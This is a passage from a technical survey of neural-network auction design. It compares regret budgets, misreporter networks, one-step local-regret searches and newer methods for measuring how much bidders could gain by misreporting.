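The method gives the designer very little control over the tradeoff between revenue and regret, which is a drawback if she has her own reasons to care about truthfulness. A public agency may want to give up more revenue than a private seller would to reduce regret, but the loss has no setting for this. The extra R also makes the balance depend on the units. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies √P − √R by 10 and R by 100, so regret counts for more even though the auction is the same.

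### A budget for regret

Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, let the designer state how much regret she will accept, as a share of revenue. Training then looks for the highest revenue within that budget. The loss is

−revenue + γ × (total regret),

with a single weight γ for all bidders. After each update of the network, the procedure adjusts the weight:

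γ ← max(0, γ + 0.5 × [log(total regret / revenue) − log(budget)]).

γ rises by 0.35 if regret is twice the budget and falls by 0.35 if regret is half the budget. This update is dual gradient descent, a standard way of finding the multiplier for a constraint. Unlike RegretNet's multipliers, γ can fall as well as rise. It also no longer has to grow forever, because the target is a small positive regret instead of zero. In the one-parameter example, a budget of 0.001 corresponds to a weight of about 16, and a budget of 0.0001 to about 50.

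Early in training, a tight budget can trap the network in an auction with no regret and little revenue. Ivanov and colleagues therefore start the budget at 1% of revenue and tighten it gradually, reaching the final value two-thirds of the way through training. The network first learns a profitable auction, and its revenue then falls as the budget shrinks. They used the same settings in every experiment, whereas RegretNet needed different schedules for different auctions. The 2026 survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* likewise describes regret budgets as a more interpretable way to trade off revenue against violations of truthfulness.

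Measuring regret as a share of revenue also removes the effect of the units used for values. With one bidder whose values range from 4 to 16 for one item and from 4 to 7 for the other, RegretNet ended with a regret of 0.0072. This is 0.07% of the revenue of 9.951, within the budget of 0.1%, although the regret itself is high compared with the figures for values between 0 and 1. The revenue was still 1.7% above the truthful optimum of 9.781.

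### How well the networks kept to their budgets

Ivanov and colleagues trained three kinds of network in five auctions, with regret budgets of 0.001 and 0.0001. They used RegretNet, EquivariantNet, which treats all bidders alike and all items alike, and their own RegretFormer, which does the same with the attention layers used in language models. Training regret ended between 0.80 and 1.73 times the budget, and was usually close to the budget.

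These ratios came from a search of 50 steps. Validation used 1,000 steps and found more profitable lies. In validation, 12 of the 15 networks exceeded the looser regret budget, by up to 82%, and all 15 exceeded the tighter one. The worst was RegretNet in the 3×10 auction, which seemed to be 10% under budget in training but had 3.71 times the allowed regret in validation.

The budget limits only the regret that the training search can find. Ivanov and colleagues suggest using more search steps during training to bring the training and validation estimates closer together, though this makes training slower. Even the validation estimates may be too low, since *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret Towards Reliable Regret Estimation* (2026) warns that a search can greatly underestimate regret if it misses the best misreport.

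### What the budgets bought

The next table shows the revenue at each budget and from two truthful alternatives, a separate Myerson auction for each item and a single Myerson auction for the whole bundle.

| Auction | RegretNet, 0.001 | RegretNet, 0.0001 | RegretFormer, 0.001 | RegretFormer, 0.0001 | Myerson, separate | Myerson, bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×2 | 0.572 | 0.551 | 0.571 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.544 |
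| 2×2 | 0.889 | 0.825 | 0.908 | 0.861 | 0.833 | 0.839 |
| 2×3 | 1.317 | 1.249 | 1.416 | 1.327 | 1.250 | 1.278 |
| 2×5 | 2.339 | 2.121 | 2.453 | 2.339 | 2.083 | 2.188 |
| 3×10 | 5.590 | 5.020 | 6.121 | 5.745 | 5.312 | 5.003 |

RegretFormer earned the most revenue of the three networks at both budgets in every auction except 1×2, where EquivariantNet earned more at the looser budget. RegretFormer's lead was largest in the 3×10 auction.

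A budget of only one thousandth can raise revenue by several percent. In the one-parameter example, it allows 3.3% more revenue than the truthful auction, and a budget of one ten-thousandth allows 1.0% more. RegretFormer's results for one bidder and two items are similar, with revenue 3.8% and 1.1% above the optimum of 0.55 at the same two budgets. The extra revenue is roughly proportional to the square root of the budget, so cutting the budget tenfold still leaves almost a third of the extra revenue.

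In the 2×2 auction, RegretFormer earned 0.908 at the looser regret budget. This is above the certified limit of 0.892 that Jiang and colleagues computed for truthful auctions, so part of the revenue must come from regret. At the tighter budget, it earned 0.861, less than the 0.876 of the best known truthful auction. RegretFormer's lead over RegretNet at the same budget may well be real, but neither of its two revenue figures shows what a truthful auction can earn.

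At the tighter budget, RegretNet and EquivariantNet both earned less than separate Myerson auctions, the simplest truthful alternative, in the 2×2, 2×3 and 3×10 settings. RegretNet's shortfall was within the variation between runs in the first two settings, but in the 3×10 setting it earned 5% less and still had some regret. RegretFormer always earned more than the Myerson auctions. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a classic truthful mechanism might earn more when any violation of truthfulness is highly undesirable.

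The designer still has to decide what budget is acceptable, without guidance from the method. The budget also limits only the total regret of all bidders, averaged over valuation profiles. A budget of 0.001 would allow one bidder to gain an amount equal to the seller's average revenue on one profile in a thousand, as long as nobody gained on the rest.

### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the augmented Lagrangian, even though budgets offer an alternative. *Hybrid Advertising in the Sponsored Search* (2025) applies it to auctions of advertising slots, and *Privacy as Commodity* (2026) applies it to a market where participants in a shared machine-learning project trade privacy. Li, Ma and Qi (2025) note in *Optimal Auction Design in the Joint Advertising* that starting values and schedules still control the balance between revenue and regret in such methods.

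Li and colleagues base the penalty on regret for each pair of bidders instead of each bidder. In their auctions, a retailer and a supplier share an advertising slot and both pay for it, and one retailer may belong to several such pairs. They compute regret by choosing the most profitable lie for each pair separately. A retailer can submit only one report for all her pairs, so the sum over pairs is at least as large as the bidders' total regret. Reducing this sum to zero would therefore make the auction truthful. But it could also rule out some truthful auctions, in which a lie improves a retailer's result in one pair and worsens it by at least as much in another.

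Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, use a relative of the regret budget for auctions of bundles, such as pairs of airport landing and take-off slots. When revenue is the goal, the main part of their loss is

−log(1 + revenue) + w × regret.

The weight w rises when regret is above a target that depends partly on revenue, and falls when regret is below it. The update rule smooths sudden changes in w and keeps it between 0.1 and 5. A similar weight steers the auction towards a chosen level of fairness between bidders.

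The upper limit keeps the penalty from overwhelming everything else, but it also limits how truthful the auction can become. Because of the logarithm, a unit of regret counts w × (1 + revenue) times as much as a unit of revenue. In the one-parameter example, this ratio cannot exceed about 5.9, so however strict the target, regret would stay at or above about 0.8% of revenue, which is eight times the looser of RegretFormer's two budgets. In other auctions, the limit depends on the scale of revenue.

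Pham and colleagues describe their targets as goals to check after training, "not as feasibility guarantees". In some of their runs, bidders paid almost the full value of what they received. They write that such high revenue may result from the chosen objective or the design of the payment network, but also from a weak penalty or a search that missed profitable lies. They therefore judge revenue and regret together on new data.

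Other researchers set a limit on regret. For a RegretNet baseline in single-item auctions, Guo and colleagues tolerated a regret of at most 0.0001. After training, they kept only the allocation network and checked separately that its allocations were compatible with truthful bidding. They did not have to rely on the regret figure because payments follow from the allocation in single-item auctions.

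## Can the search be made cheaper without weakening it?

More search steps during training would find more of the profitable lies, but the search already takes most of the training time. With three bidders and minibatches of 128 profiles, 25 steps per misreport require 9,600 evaluations of the auction network per update, or 3.84 billion over 400,000 updates. *Accelerating Automated Auction Design using Sufficiency of Local Incentive Compatibility* (Okada, 2025) reports RegretNet's training times with 25 steps and with one. The difference implies that the search takes about 84% of training time, both with two bidders and two items and with three bidders and ten items.

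RegretNet's stored misreports save some computation, but only if training reuses the same profiles. A designer who draws new profiles for every update has to start each search from scratch. Researchers have also tried to reduce the computation by training a second network to predict the misreports, or by searching only near the truthful report.

### A network that predicts the lies

Rahme and colleagues reasoned that two nearly identical valuation profiles should have nearly identical best misreports, so solving for each separately is wasteful. ALGnet's second network, the misreporter, therefore takes any valuation profile and outputs a misreport for each bidder. In the one-parameter example with c = 0.8, the best misreport is always 0.625 times the bidder's value. A network only has to learn that factor once, whereas a search has to be run again for each value.

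The misreporter's loss is the bidders' total utility from lying, with a minus sign:

misreporter loss = −average of [ sum over i of u_i(v_i; (M_i(v), v_-i)) ].

Here M_i(v) is the misreport that the network predicts for bidder i on profile v. The loss omits the utility from telling the truth because the misreporter cannot affect it, so minimizing this loss also maximizes the measured regret. The mechanism has its own loss, which is the fixed combination of revenue and regret that needs no schedule. Its regret is computed at the predicted misreports.

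Rahme and colleagues describe this as a game between an auctioneer and a misreporter. The game isn't zero-sum, because a change in the mechanism can benefit both players. If c falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in the worked example, the most a bidder with value 0.5 can get rises from 0.078 to 0.125. The auctioneer's score, √P − √R, also rises from 0.323 to 0.408, because regret falls to zero.

In each round, the procedure draws 500 profiles, updates the misreporter 100 times and then updates the mechanism once. The misreporter needs many updates because the best lies change whenever the mechanism does, and an outdated misreporter would direct the penalty at lies that are no longer profitable. During the first 40,000 to 60,000 rounds, the procedure replaces the misreporter with a randomly initialized one every 800 or 1,600 rounds. Rahme and colleagues found that this wasn't necessary but sped up training.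 A new misreporter may also find lies that the old one had stopped producing.

The table shows ALGnet's results, averaged over five training runs, alongside the optimal revenue where it is known and RegretNet's published revenue otherwise.

| Setting | ALGnet's revenue | Comparison | ALGnet's estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items, values from 4 to 16 and from 4 to 7 | 9.737 | 9.781 (optimal) | 0.00075 |
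| 1 bidder, 2 items, heavy-tailed values | 0.1712 | 0.1706 (optimal) | 0.00014 |
| 1×10 | 3.487 | 3.461 (RegretNet) | 0.00165 |
| 2×2 | 0.879 | 0.878 (RegretNet) | 0.00058 |
| 3×10 | 5.562 | 5.541 (RegretNet) | 0.00193 |
| 5×10 | 6.781 | 6.778 (RegretNet) | 0.00385 |

The misreporter clearly works as a replacement for the search, at least by these measures. ALGnet's lead over RegretNet exceeds the variation between runs only in the 1×10 auction.

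It is less clear that the misreporter saves any computation. Rahme and colleagues call their training more efficient, and their plots for one bidder and two items show ALGnet approaching the optimal auction in fewer passes through the data. But they give no running times. In their settings, ALGnet makes 100 misreporter updates on 500 profiles in each of 160,000 to 240,000 rounds, so it evaluates six to nine times as many misreports as RegretNet does in a full training run. Even if the hardware processes a whole batch at once, ALGnet takes at least 16 million sequential search steps, compared with 10 million for RegretNet. Fewer misreporter updates might have been enough, but Rahme and colleagues list only this setting.

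The advantage is easier to see when the data keep changing. Rahme and colleagues tested this with one bidder and two items. They drew values uniformly from 0 to 1 + t and slowly raised t from 0 to 1, which doubled the optimal revenue from 0.55 to 1.10. They compared ALGnet with ordinary RegretNet, which trained only on profiles from the start of the period, and with an online version that received new profiles throughout but began every search from random misreports. ALGnet learned a good auction sooner than either, with a larger lead over the online version. It also kept adapting as values rose, which ordinary RegretNet could not do.

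This test doesn't isolate the misreporter's contribution, because ALGnet's loss function stayed the same over time while RegretNet's penalty weights kept growing. The change in values was also easy to adapt to. Doubling every value doubles the optimal prices and leaves the rest of the auction unchanged, so what the misreporter had learned about profitable lies remained useful.

### What a misreporter can overlook

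A search handles each profile separately, but the misreporter has to fit all of them with one smooth function, so it can miss lies that are profitable only in a small region. Suppose one profile in a thousand lets a bidder gain 0.5. That adds 0.0005 to expected regret, nearly as much as ALGnet's entire estimated regret in the 2×2 auction. Yet such a profile appears only once every two batches on average, and the misreporter must learn to output a very different misreport for it than for nearby profiles. If it doesn't, the mechanism's loss contains no penalty for that lie.

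The best misreport can also change abruptly. A bidder might do best by understating her value on one side of a boundary and overstating it on the other. A continuous network's output can't change abruptly, so near the boundary it has to pass through the reports in between, which may gain the bidder nothing.

A small error in choosing a misreport can also turn a gain into a loss. Under the half-price rule, where the winner pays half her own report, a bidder with value 0.8 facing a rival's report of 0.5 gains 0.145 by reporting 0.51 instead of 0.8. If she reports 0.49, she loses the item and is 0.4 worse off than if she had reported truthfully. A misreporter that can't predict the rival's report to within 0.01 does better by staying well above it, and so underestimates the gain. In trained auctions, the change from losing to winning is more gradual than this, but the networks come closest to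 the optimal auctions when that change is abrupt.

One later measurement is consistent with this concern. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) applied RegretNet's thorough test search to both systems in the 3×10 auction and found a regret of 0.0048 for ALGnet and 0.0016 for RegretNet. The systems are also trained with different loss functions, so the misreporter may not be the only cause of the difference in regret.

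A predictor that took the mechanism as input would not have to be retrained whenever the mechanism changed. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) do this for games in which each player has a short list of actions. They freeze a network already trained to predict equilibrium play from a table of payoffs, then train a second network to design the payoffs. For each task, such as writing contracts for teams or scheduling jobs on machines, one designer network handles all game sizes from 2 to 16 actions per player. The training gradient has to pass through the predictor because the designer's objective depends on how the equilibrium changes with the payoffs, and the envelope theorem doesn't remove that effect.

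An auction with many items does not fit into such a table. With only ten possible values per item, a bidder in a ten-item auction has ten billion possible reports. A misreporter for arbitrary auctions would need a more compact description of the mechanism.

### One step from the truth

Okada instead shortens the search. For each bidder, the search starts at her true values and takes one ascent step. The penalty uses the resulting gain, which Okada calls local regret. Both this version and the 25-step baseline used the regret budgets of Ivanov and colleagues, because penalty schedules designed for ordinary regret might not suit the smaller local regrets. After training, Okada measured the regret of both with a long search from 1,000 random starting points on each of 10,000 profiles.

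| Auction | Revenue, 25 steps | Revenue, 1 step | Regret, 25 steps | Regret, 1 step | Hours, 25 steps | Hours, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.0004 | 0.0007 | 2.94 | 0.58 |
| 2×5 | 2.310 | 2.257 | 0.0015 | 0.0016 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| 3×10 | 5.635 | 5.675 | 0.0022 | 0.0061 | 6.51 | 1.27 |
| 1×2, values from 4 to 16 and from 4 to 7 | 9.896 | 9.826 | 0.0072 | 0.0077 | 1.87 | 0.52 |
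| 2×2, each bidder wants only one item | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 2.94 | 0.57 |

Training the one-step version was about five times faster than training the original in four of the five auctions, and 3.6 times faster in the one with a single bidder. Its regret was higher in every auction, and almost three times as high in the 3×10 auction, although Okada describes both regret and revenue as comparable to the original's. The one-step version earned less revenue in three of the auctions. In the other two, it earned less than 1% more, with more than twice the regret.

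Part of the extra regret may come from the budget rather than from profitable misreports that the search cannot detect. One step finds only part of the available gain, so a budget for local regret permits more true regret than the same budget for the 25-step figure. In the one-parameter example with a step size of 0.1, one step finds 29% of the gain at c = 0.8 and about 19% when c is close to its truthful value of 1/2. Near that value, a budget for local regret would allow about five times as much regret as intended. The designer could correct for this with a tighter budget, since in this example the local gain disappears only when the auction is truthful. Whether that holds for auctions in general depends on the theorem that Okada relies on.

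### Why small lies can stand in for large ones

In *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, Carroll (2012) proved that a mechanism that rules out every profitable small lie is fully truthful in many common settings. For an auction with additive values, the main requirement is that a bidder's possible valuations form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible. This holds when each item's value can be anything from 0 to 1. The theorem would not apply if every bidder's value were either below 0.2 or above 0.8, because no series of small lies would cross the gap.

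Local truthfulness here means that each valuation has a neighbourhood in which a bidder with that valuation cannot gain by reporting a neighbouring one, and a bidder with a neighbouring valuation cannot gain by reporting the original valuation.

The proof breaks a large lie into small ones. Take a bidder with true values v who considers reporting b. Divide the straight line from v to b into K equal steps, giving valuations v_0 = v, v_1 and so on up to v_K = b, and let x_k and p_k be the allocation and payment that follow from reporting v_k. If the steps are short enough, local truthfulness gives two inequalities for each pair of neighbours:

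v_k · x_k − p_k ≥ v_k · x_(k+1) − p_(k+1)

v_(k+1) · x_(k+1) − p_(k+1) ≥ v_(k+1) · x_k − p_k.

The dot means multiplying each item's value by its probability and adding up. Now multiply the first inequality by k + 1 and the second by k, and add them. Because (k + 1)v_k − k·v_(k+1) = v, the sum simplifies to

v · x_k − p_k ≥ v · x_(k+1) − p_(k+1).

So the bidder with true values v likes each outcome along the line at least as much as the next one. She therefore likes the outcome of reporting v at least as much as the outcome of reporting b, however far b is from v.

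Carroll proves this for general lotteries over outcomes, so values need not be additive. The argument relies only on a bidder's utility being linear in the values she reports. It would also cover auctions like those of Pham and colleagues, in which bidders report a value for every bundle, as long as the possible bundle values form a convex set. A search that takes little computation would be especially useful there, because ten items make 1,023 bundles.

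### How small gains add up

The theorem assumes that the gain from small lies is exactly zero, which a trained network never quite achieves. Suppose each of the two inequalities can fail by up to ε. By the same calculation, the bidder could then gain up to (2k + 1)ε from step k, and up to K²ε over all K steps. With 100 steps, a local gain of 0.00005 could become a gain of 0.5.

This can happen in an auction for one item where a bidder who reports b gets the item with probability 1 − b and also receives b²/2 in cash. If her true value is v, her utility is v(1 − b) + b²/2, so she gains d²/2 by misreporting her value by d. She gains 0.00005 if she misreports by 0.01, but 0.5 if her value is 1 and she reports 0, which equals the limit in the calculation.

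The one-step search fails completely on the same auction. The slope of the bidder's utility at b = v is zero for every v, so the search stays at the truthful report and finds no regret. But the truth is her worst report, and the expected regret is 0.29. No seller would want this auction, and RegretNet could not produce it, because it pays bidders and RegretNet cannot. A milder version does fit RegretNet's payment rule. If values run from 0.5 to 1, the auction can sell the item with probability 1 − b/2 for a payment of 0.4 − b²/4. A bidder who misreports by d then gains d²/4, and the one-step search still finds no regret.

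Carroll points out that when a mechanism is smooth, first- and second-order conditions can be used to check local truthfulness. One gradient step from the truthful report tests only the first-order condition, that the slope of the agent's utility is zero there, so it can't distinguish a maximum from a minimum. Taking a few steps from a point slightly away from the truth would distinguish them, but would give up some of the computation saved.

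Local truthfulness also has to hold in both directions. In an example adapted from Carroll, the seller gives the item to anyone who reports less than 0.5 and pays everyone else 0.5 in cash. A bidder with value 0.9 gets the cash but would prefer the item, and a bidder with value 0.2 gets the item but would prefer the cash. Neither can change her outcome with a small enough lie, and a bidder with value exactly 0.5 is indifferent, so the first half of local truthfulness holds everywhere. The second half fails at 0.5 because a bidder with a value just below it, such as 0.49, would gain by reporting 0.5.

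Okada notes in a footnote that Carroll's result requires checking misreports in both directions between neighbouring valuations, but the penalty tests only whether a bidder gains by moving away from her own true values. This would be enough if the search covered the same fixed distance around every valuation, since each neighbour would then also be tested as the true type. In the cash example, a thorough search within 0.02 of a value of 0.49 would find the profitable report of 0.5. A single gradient step would not, because the outcome is flat around 0.49 and the gradient there is zero. A neural network would smooth out the jump and create some slope near 0.5, but only the few bidders with values in that narrow band would reveal the problem.

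With many items, even a small neighbourhood contains many directions. Carroll warns that when valuations have many dimensions, checking local constraints directly can still mean checking many of them. *Convex Choice* (2024), a later theoretical paper, is more sceptical and calls this kind of result "generally inadequate" for making incentive constraints tractable in several dimensions. Okada's sharpest rise in regret came in the auction with the most items, which fits this difficulty, though five auctions are too few to establish a pattern.

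The local-to-global result has an approximate version for markets without money. *Local Sufficiency for Partial Strategyproofness* (2020) studies mechanisms in which participants rank outcomes, and grades truthfulness on a scale where 1 means fully truthful. A grade of r against small lies guarantees only r² against all lies, so 0.9 becomes 0.81. Okada leaves open whether a single gradient step has a comparable guarantee in auctions.

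Without such a guarantee, a designer who uses either shortcut needs a thorough search after training, which can take far longer than the training itself. You and colleagues needed 217 hours to get a stable estimate of ALGnet's regret in the 5×10 auction when they started from random misreports. They cut the time for large auctions to a few hours by choosing the starting points one item at a time.

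## How often does the search miss the most profitable misreport?

Even a thorough search after training can miss the most profitable misreport. The estimated regret is the gain from a misreport the search found, so the true regret is at least that high, and it can be much higher if the search missed a better misreport. In January 2026, You and colleagues retested four well-known auction networks. For each network, they found more regret in at least one auction than the network's own test procedure had. RegretNet's estimated regret rose by about a tenth in its largest auction, and the estimate for one version of RegretFormer was several hundred times the original figure.

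### How a search gets stuck

In the one-parameter example, the graph of a bidder's utility against her report has a single hill, so a search that follows the slope climbs towards the top from any starting point. In a trained network, the same graph can have several hills with flat ground between them.

Suppose an auction sells an item for 0.5 to anyone who reports at least 0.5, but has a flaw and also sells it for 0.1 to anyone who reports between 0.15 and 0.2. A bidder with value 0.8 gains 0.3 by reporting truthfully and 0.7 by reporting 0.18, so her regret is 0.4. A neural network would smooth the jumps, which creates slopes close to them. A search that starts at 0.8 stays there because her utility is flat around that point. A search that starts just below 0.5 climbs to 0.5 and stops, where she gains no more than by telling the truth. Only a search that starts in or very near the range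 from 0.15 to 0.2 finds the profitable misreport, and all the others give an estimated regret of zero.

The result therefore depends on the search settings. Steps of 0.1 can jump over a window 0.05 wide. Steps of 0.001 are small enough to land in it, but the search needs many of them to get there. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves each reported value by roughly the step size at most, so 100 of these small steps shift a value by at most about 0.1, and crossing the whole range takes about 1,000.

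More starting points help, but less so as the number of items grows. Suppose a search finds the best misreport only if it starts in the correct half of every item's range. With two items, a random start has a one in four chance of success. With ten items, the chance is 1 in 1,024, so a search from 1,000 random starts would still miss the best misreport 38% of the time. The demonstration by Dütting and colleagues, in which ten random misreports all converged to the truthful report, used a bidder with only two items.

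Training can make profitable lies harder to find. The penalty falls when the network makes a lie less profitable, but it falls just as much when the network flattens the slope the search follows to find it, because the search then stops before reaching the lie. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers call this gradient masking.

### Attacking one network with another's lies

Ivanov and colleagues considered this possibility when they introduced RegretFormer in 2022. RegretFormer earned more than RegretNet at the same regret budget, but the search might have worked less well on its attention layers, because it finds its slopes by backpropagating through the network under attack. To test this, they tried misreports found against one network on another. If misreports found against network B gain bidders more in network A's auction than those found against A itself, the search on A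 has missed more profitable misreports.

The table shows the results for three bidders and ten items, with regret in thousandths, as in all the tables below.

| Network under attack | RegretNet's misreports | EquivariantNet's misreports | RegretFormer's misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1.98 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| EquivariantNet | 0.35 | 1.68 | 0.14 |
| RegretFormer | 1.78 | 1.78 | 2.22 |

RegretFormer passed this test. Its own misreports did best here, and in the four smaller auctions the other networks' misreports never beat them by more than 0.11 thousandths, which is less than the variation between runs. The last row is a little odd, since misreports tailored to two very different networks worked almost as well on RegretFormer as its own did. That could mean that many different lies were profitable, but it doesn't prove that the search missed a better one.

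Testing a network with misreports found for a different network can reveal that its own search was poor. Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks to handle ten auction sizes at once. In all ten sizes, misreports found for RegretFormer gained more when used against EquivariantNet than the misreports found for EquivariantNet itself. With two bidders and seven items, they gained 0.0195, compared with 0.0036 for EquivariantNet's own. EquivariantNet's unusually high revenue in these auctions had come with far more regret than its own search found.

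In their other check, Ivanov and colleagues trained a RegretNet and an EquivariantNet to copy RegretFormer's outputs, searched for lies against the copies, and tried those lies on RegretFormer. In the 3×10 auction, lies found against the RegretNet copy gained 2.58 thousandths against RegretFormer, compared with 2.38 for lies found against RegretFormer directly. The RegretNet copy earned the same revenue as RegretFormer but had a regret of 27 thousandths. They took this as further evidence that RegretFormer was genuinely better, because a RegretNet could match its revenue only with much more regret.

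You et al. call such checks necessary but not sufficient. A network that fails has more regret than its own search found, but one that passes may still have a profitable lie that every search missed. All of these searches used the same step size and number of steps, so they could all miss a lie that is hard to reach with steps of 0.1. A search against RegretNet also follows RegretNet's weaknesses, so it would find a flaw that only RegretFormer has only by chance. The copies only partly solve this problem, because they were trained to imitate RegretFormer at truthful reports and at the misreports that the usual search found, and may not reproduce its flaws elsewhere.

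### Four networks, four test procedures

Researchers have no standard procedure for measuring regret. You et al. compared the settings used to measure it for RegretNet, ALGnet, RegretFormer and CITransNet, an attention-based network that also takes descriptions of the bidders and items as input.

| Network | Step size | Random starts | Steps per start | Total steps per bidder and profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
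| RegretNet | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| ALGnet | 0.001 | 300 | 300 | 90,000 |
| RegretFormer | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| CITransNet | 0.001 | 100 | 200 | 20,000 |

RegretNet's search takes 2,000 times as many steps as RegretFormer's, yet papers have compared the resulting regrets as if they measured the same thing. You et al. tested how much the search settings matter by applying three of the procedures to each of three networks in the 3×10 auction.

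| Test procedure | Regret of RegretNet | Regret of ALGnet | Regret of RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet's | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet's | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer's | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

No procedure was best for every network, and a longer search did not always find more regret. ALGnet's fine steps found only a quarter of the known regret in RegretNet. In RegretFormer, though, they found 28 times as much as RegretFormer's own procedure and almost 14 times as much as RegretNet's, with less than a twentieth of RegretNet's steps. In ALGnet, RegretFormer's 1,000 coarse steps from a single start found two and a half times as much regret as ALGnet's own 90,000 fine steps.

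ALGnet's procedure mostly fails on ALGnet because it stops too early. You and colleagues varied the number of steps and starts in the 3×10 auction:

| Steps per start | Regret, 300 starts | Regret, 1,000 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 300 | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| 500 | 3.89 | 4.46 |
| 1,000 | 4.63 | 4.77 |
| 2,000 | 4.67 | 4.78 |

With 300 starts, going from 100 to 2,000 steps raised the estimate 33-fold. The estimate levelled off at around 1,000 steps, which is about how many steps of 0.001 it takes to cross the whole range of values. The number of starts mattered much only when searches were short, probably because more starts raise the chance that one begins near a good misreport. In long enough searches, going from 300 to 1,000 starts raised the estimate by only 2%.

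With five bidders and ten items, a 3-hour search from 300 starts, with 100 steps each, found a regret of 0.00015. The estimate levelled off at 0.00524 in a 217-hour search, which used 1,000 starts of 2,000 steps each for each of the five bidders on 10,000 profiles, or 100 billion steps in total.

### A lower bound from single-item lies

You and colleagues provide a cheap way to detect a failed search. Let R_ij be the most that bidder i can gain by misreporting her value for item j while telling the truth about every other item. Her full regret is a maximum over all possible reports, and the best lie about item j is one of those reports. Her regret is therefore at least R_ij for every j, and so

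regret_i ≥ max over j of R_ij.

This bound needs no gradients, because a single item's values are easy to list. You et al. try 1,000 evenly spaced values per item. The best value on this grid is a misreport the bidder could make, so the bound holds even if the true best value lies between two grid points. With ten items, this takes 10,000 evaluations per bidder and profile, whereas trying every combination of values would take 10^30.

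In the 3×10 auction, the lower bound on ALGnet's regret averaged 2.17 thousandths, but ALGnet's own procedure found only 1.56. The procedure could change all ten values, yet it found less regret than the best misreport of a single value, so it must have missed more profitable misreports. An estimate above the bound may still be far too low, because the bound misses much of the regret when the best misreport changes several values at once. In the 5×10 auction, ALGnet's procedure found 2.48, close to the bound of 2.49, but the long search found 5.24.

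You et al. therefore also add up the single-item gains, which they call item-wise regret. This sum can be higher or lower than the actual regret. Suppose a seller always sells two items together for 0.3, and a bidder values them at 0.6 and 0.7. If the seller takes 0.1 off the price for anyone who reports less than 0.2 for either item, each single-item lie gains 0.1. The sum is 0.2, but the bidder can get the discount only once, so her regret is 0.1. If the discount instead requires low reports for both items, neither single-item lie gains anything, so the sum is 0, but the regret is still 0.1.

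The sum is at most the number of items times the true regret, but it has no similar lower bound. You and colleagues argue that the sum falls far short of the true regret only when an auction severely violates truthfulness. But in the example, the sum would still miss all of the regret if the discount were 0.001 instead of 0.1. The absolute error would then be small, but a tester can't know that without already knowing the regret.

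For ALGnet, the sum was a good rough estimate of regret. You and colleagues could search exhaustively in the three auctions with two items, where the sum was 0% to 29% above the regret they found. In the 3×10 auction, the sum was 6.28 thousandths, compared with about 4.7 from the long search.

### Better starting points

The single-item lies also make good starting points for an ordinary gradient search. For each bidder and profile, You and colleagues start from the following reports:

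- the best single-item lies for all items combined into one report
- each item's best lie on its own, with the truth about the other items
- k randomly altered copies of the combined report
- k randomly altered copies of the truth
- k completely random reports

This makes 1 + m + 3k starts for m items. With k = 0 for RegretNet and ALGnet, an auction with ten items needs only 11 starts. For RegretFormer, the estimate didn't stop rising until k = 80, which makes 251 starts for the same auction.

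In ALGnet's 5×10 auction, this guided search found 5.25 thousandths in 1.2 hours, almost exactly what the long search found. In the 2×2 auction, it found 0.71 in a minute and a half, while an exhaustive search took more than a day to find 0.72.

With k = 0, the guided search can miss misreports that are profitable only when the reports on both items change. If the seller in the example gives the discount only for low reports on both items, the single-item search finds nothing and every starting point is the truthful report. The price is flat there, so the search never leaves it. Adding some random starts would reduce this risk. You et al. describe random starts as a safety measure, but left them out for RegretNet and ALGnet because the results had already converged without them.

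### The new measurements

The table compares each network's own test procedure with the guided search. The percentages after RegretFormer's name are its regret budgets as a share of revenue.

| Network | Auction | Own procedure | Guided search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1×2 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| RegretNet | 2×2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| RegretNet | 3×10 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.0 |
| RegretNet | 5×10 | 4.72 | 5.25 | 1.1 |
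| ALGnet | 1×2 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| ALGnet | 2×2 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| ALGnet | 3×10 | 1.56 | 4.73 | 3.0 |
| ALGnet | 5×10 | 2.48 | 5.19 | 2.1 |
| RegretFormer, 0.1% | 1×2 | 1.21 | 1.71 | 1.4 |
| RegretFormer, 0.1% | 2×2 | 0.59 | 21.65 | 37 |
| RegretFormer, 0.1% | 2×5 | 1.54 | 42.55 | 28 |
| RegretFormer, 0.1% | 3×10 | 5.17 | 365.80 | 71 |
| RegretFormer, 0.01% | 1×2 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 2.3 |
| RegretFormer, 0.01% | 2×2 | 0.04 | 18.31 | 460 |
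| CITransNet | 2×5, with context | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.3 |
| CITransNet | 3×10, with context | 0.24 | 4.82 | 20 |

RegretNet's original figures hold up well. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the guided search used very few starting points for RegretNet, and the cross-comparison never tested it with steps that were both small and numerous enough to cross the whole range. ALGnet's and CITransNet's original figures are misleading in the larger auctions, but even the corrected figures are below 0.006.

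RegretFormer's regret is much larger in the 3×10 auction, where the right misreports would gain each bidder 0.366 on average. Even if every item went to the bidder who valued it most, the three bidders would receive items worth an average of 7.5 in total. They pay 6.18, so a truthful bidder's average utility is at most 0.44, and misreporting would raise it by at least 83%. The three bidders' total regret is about 18% of revenue, while the training budget allowed 0.1%.

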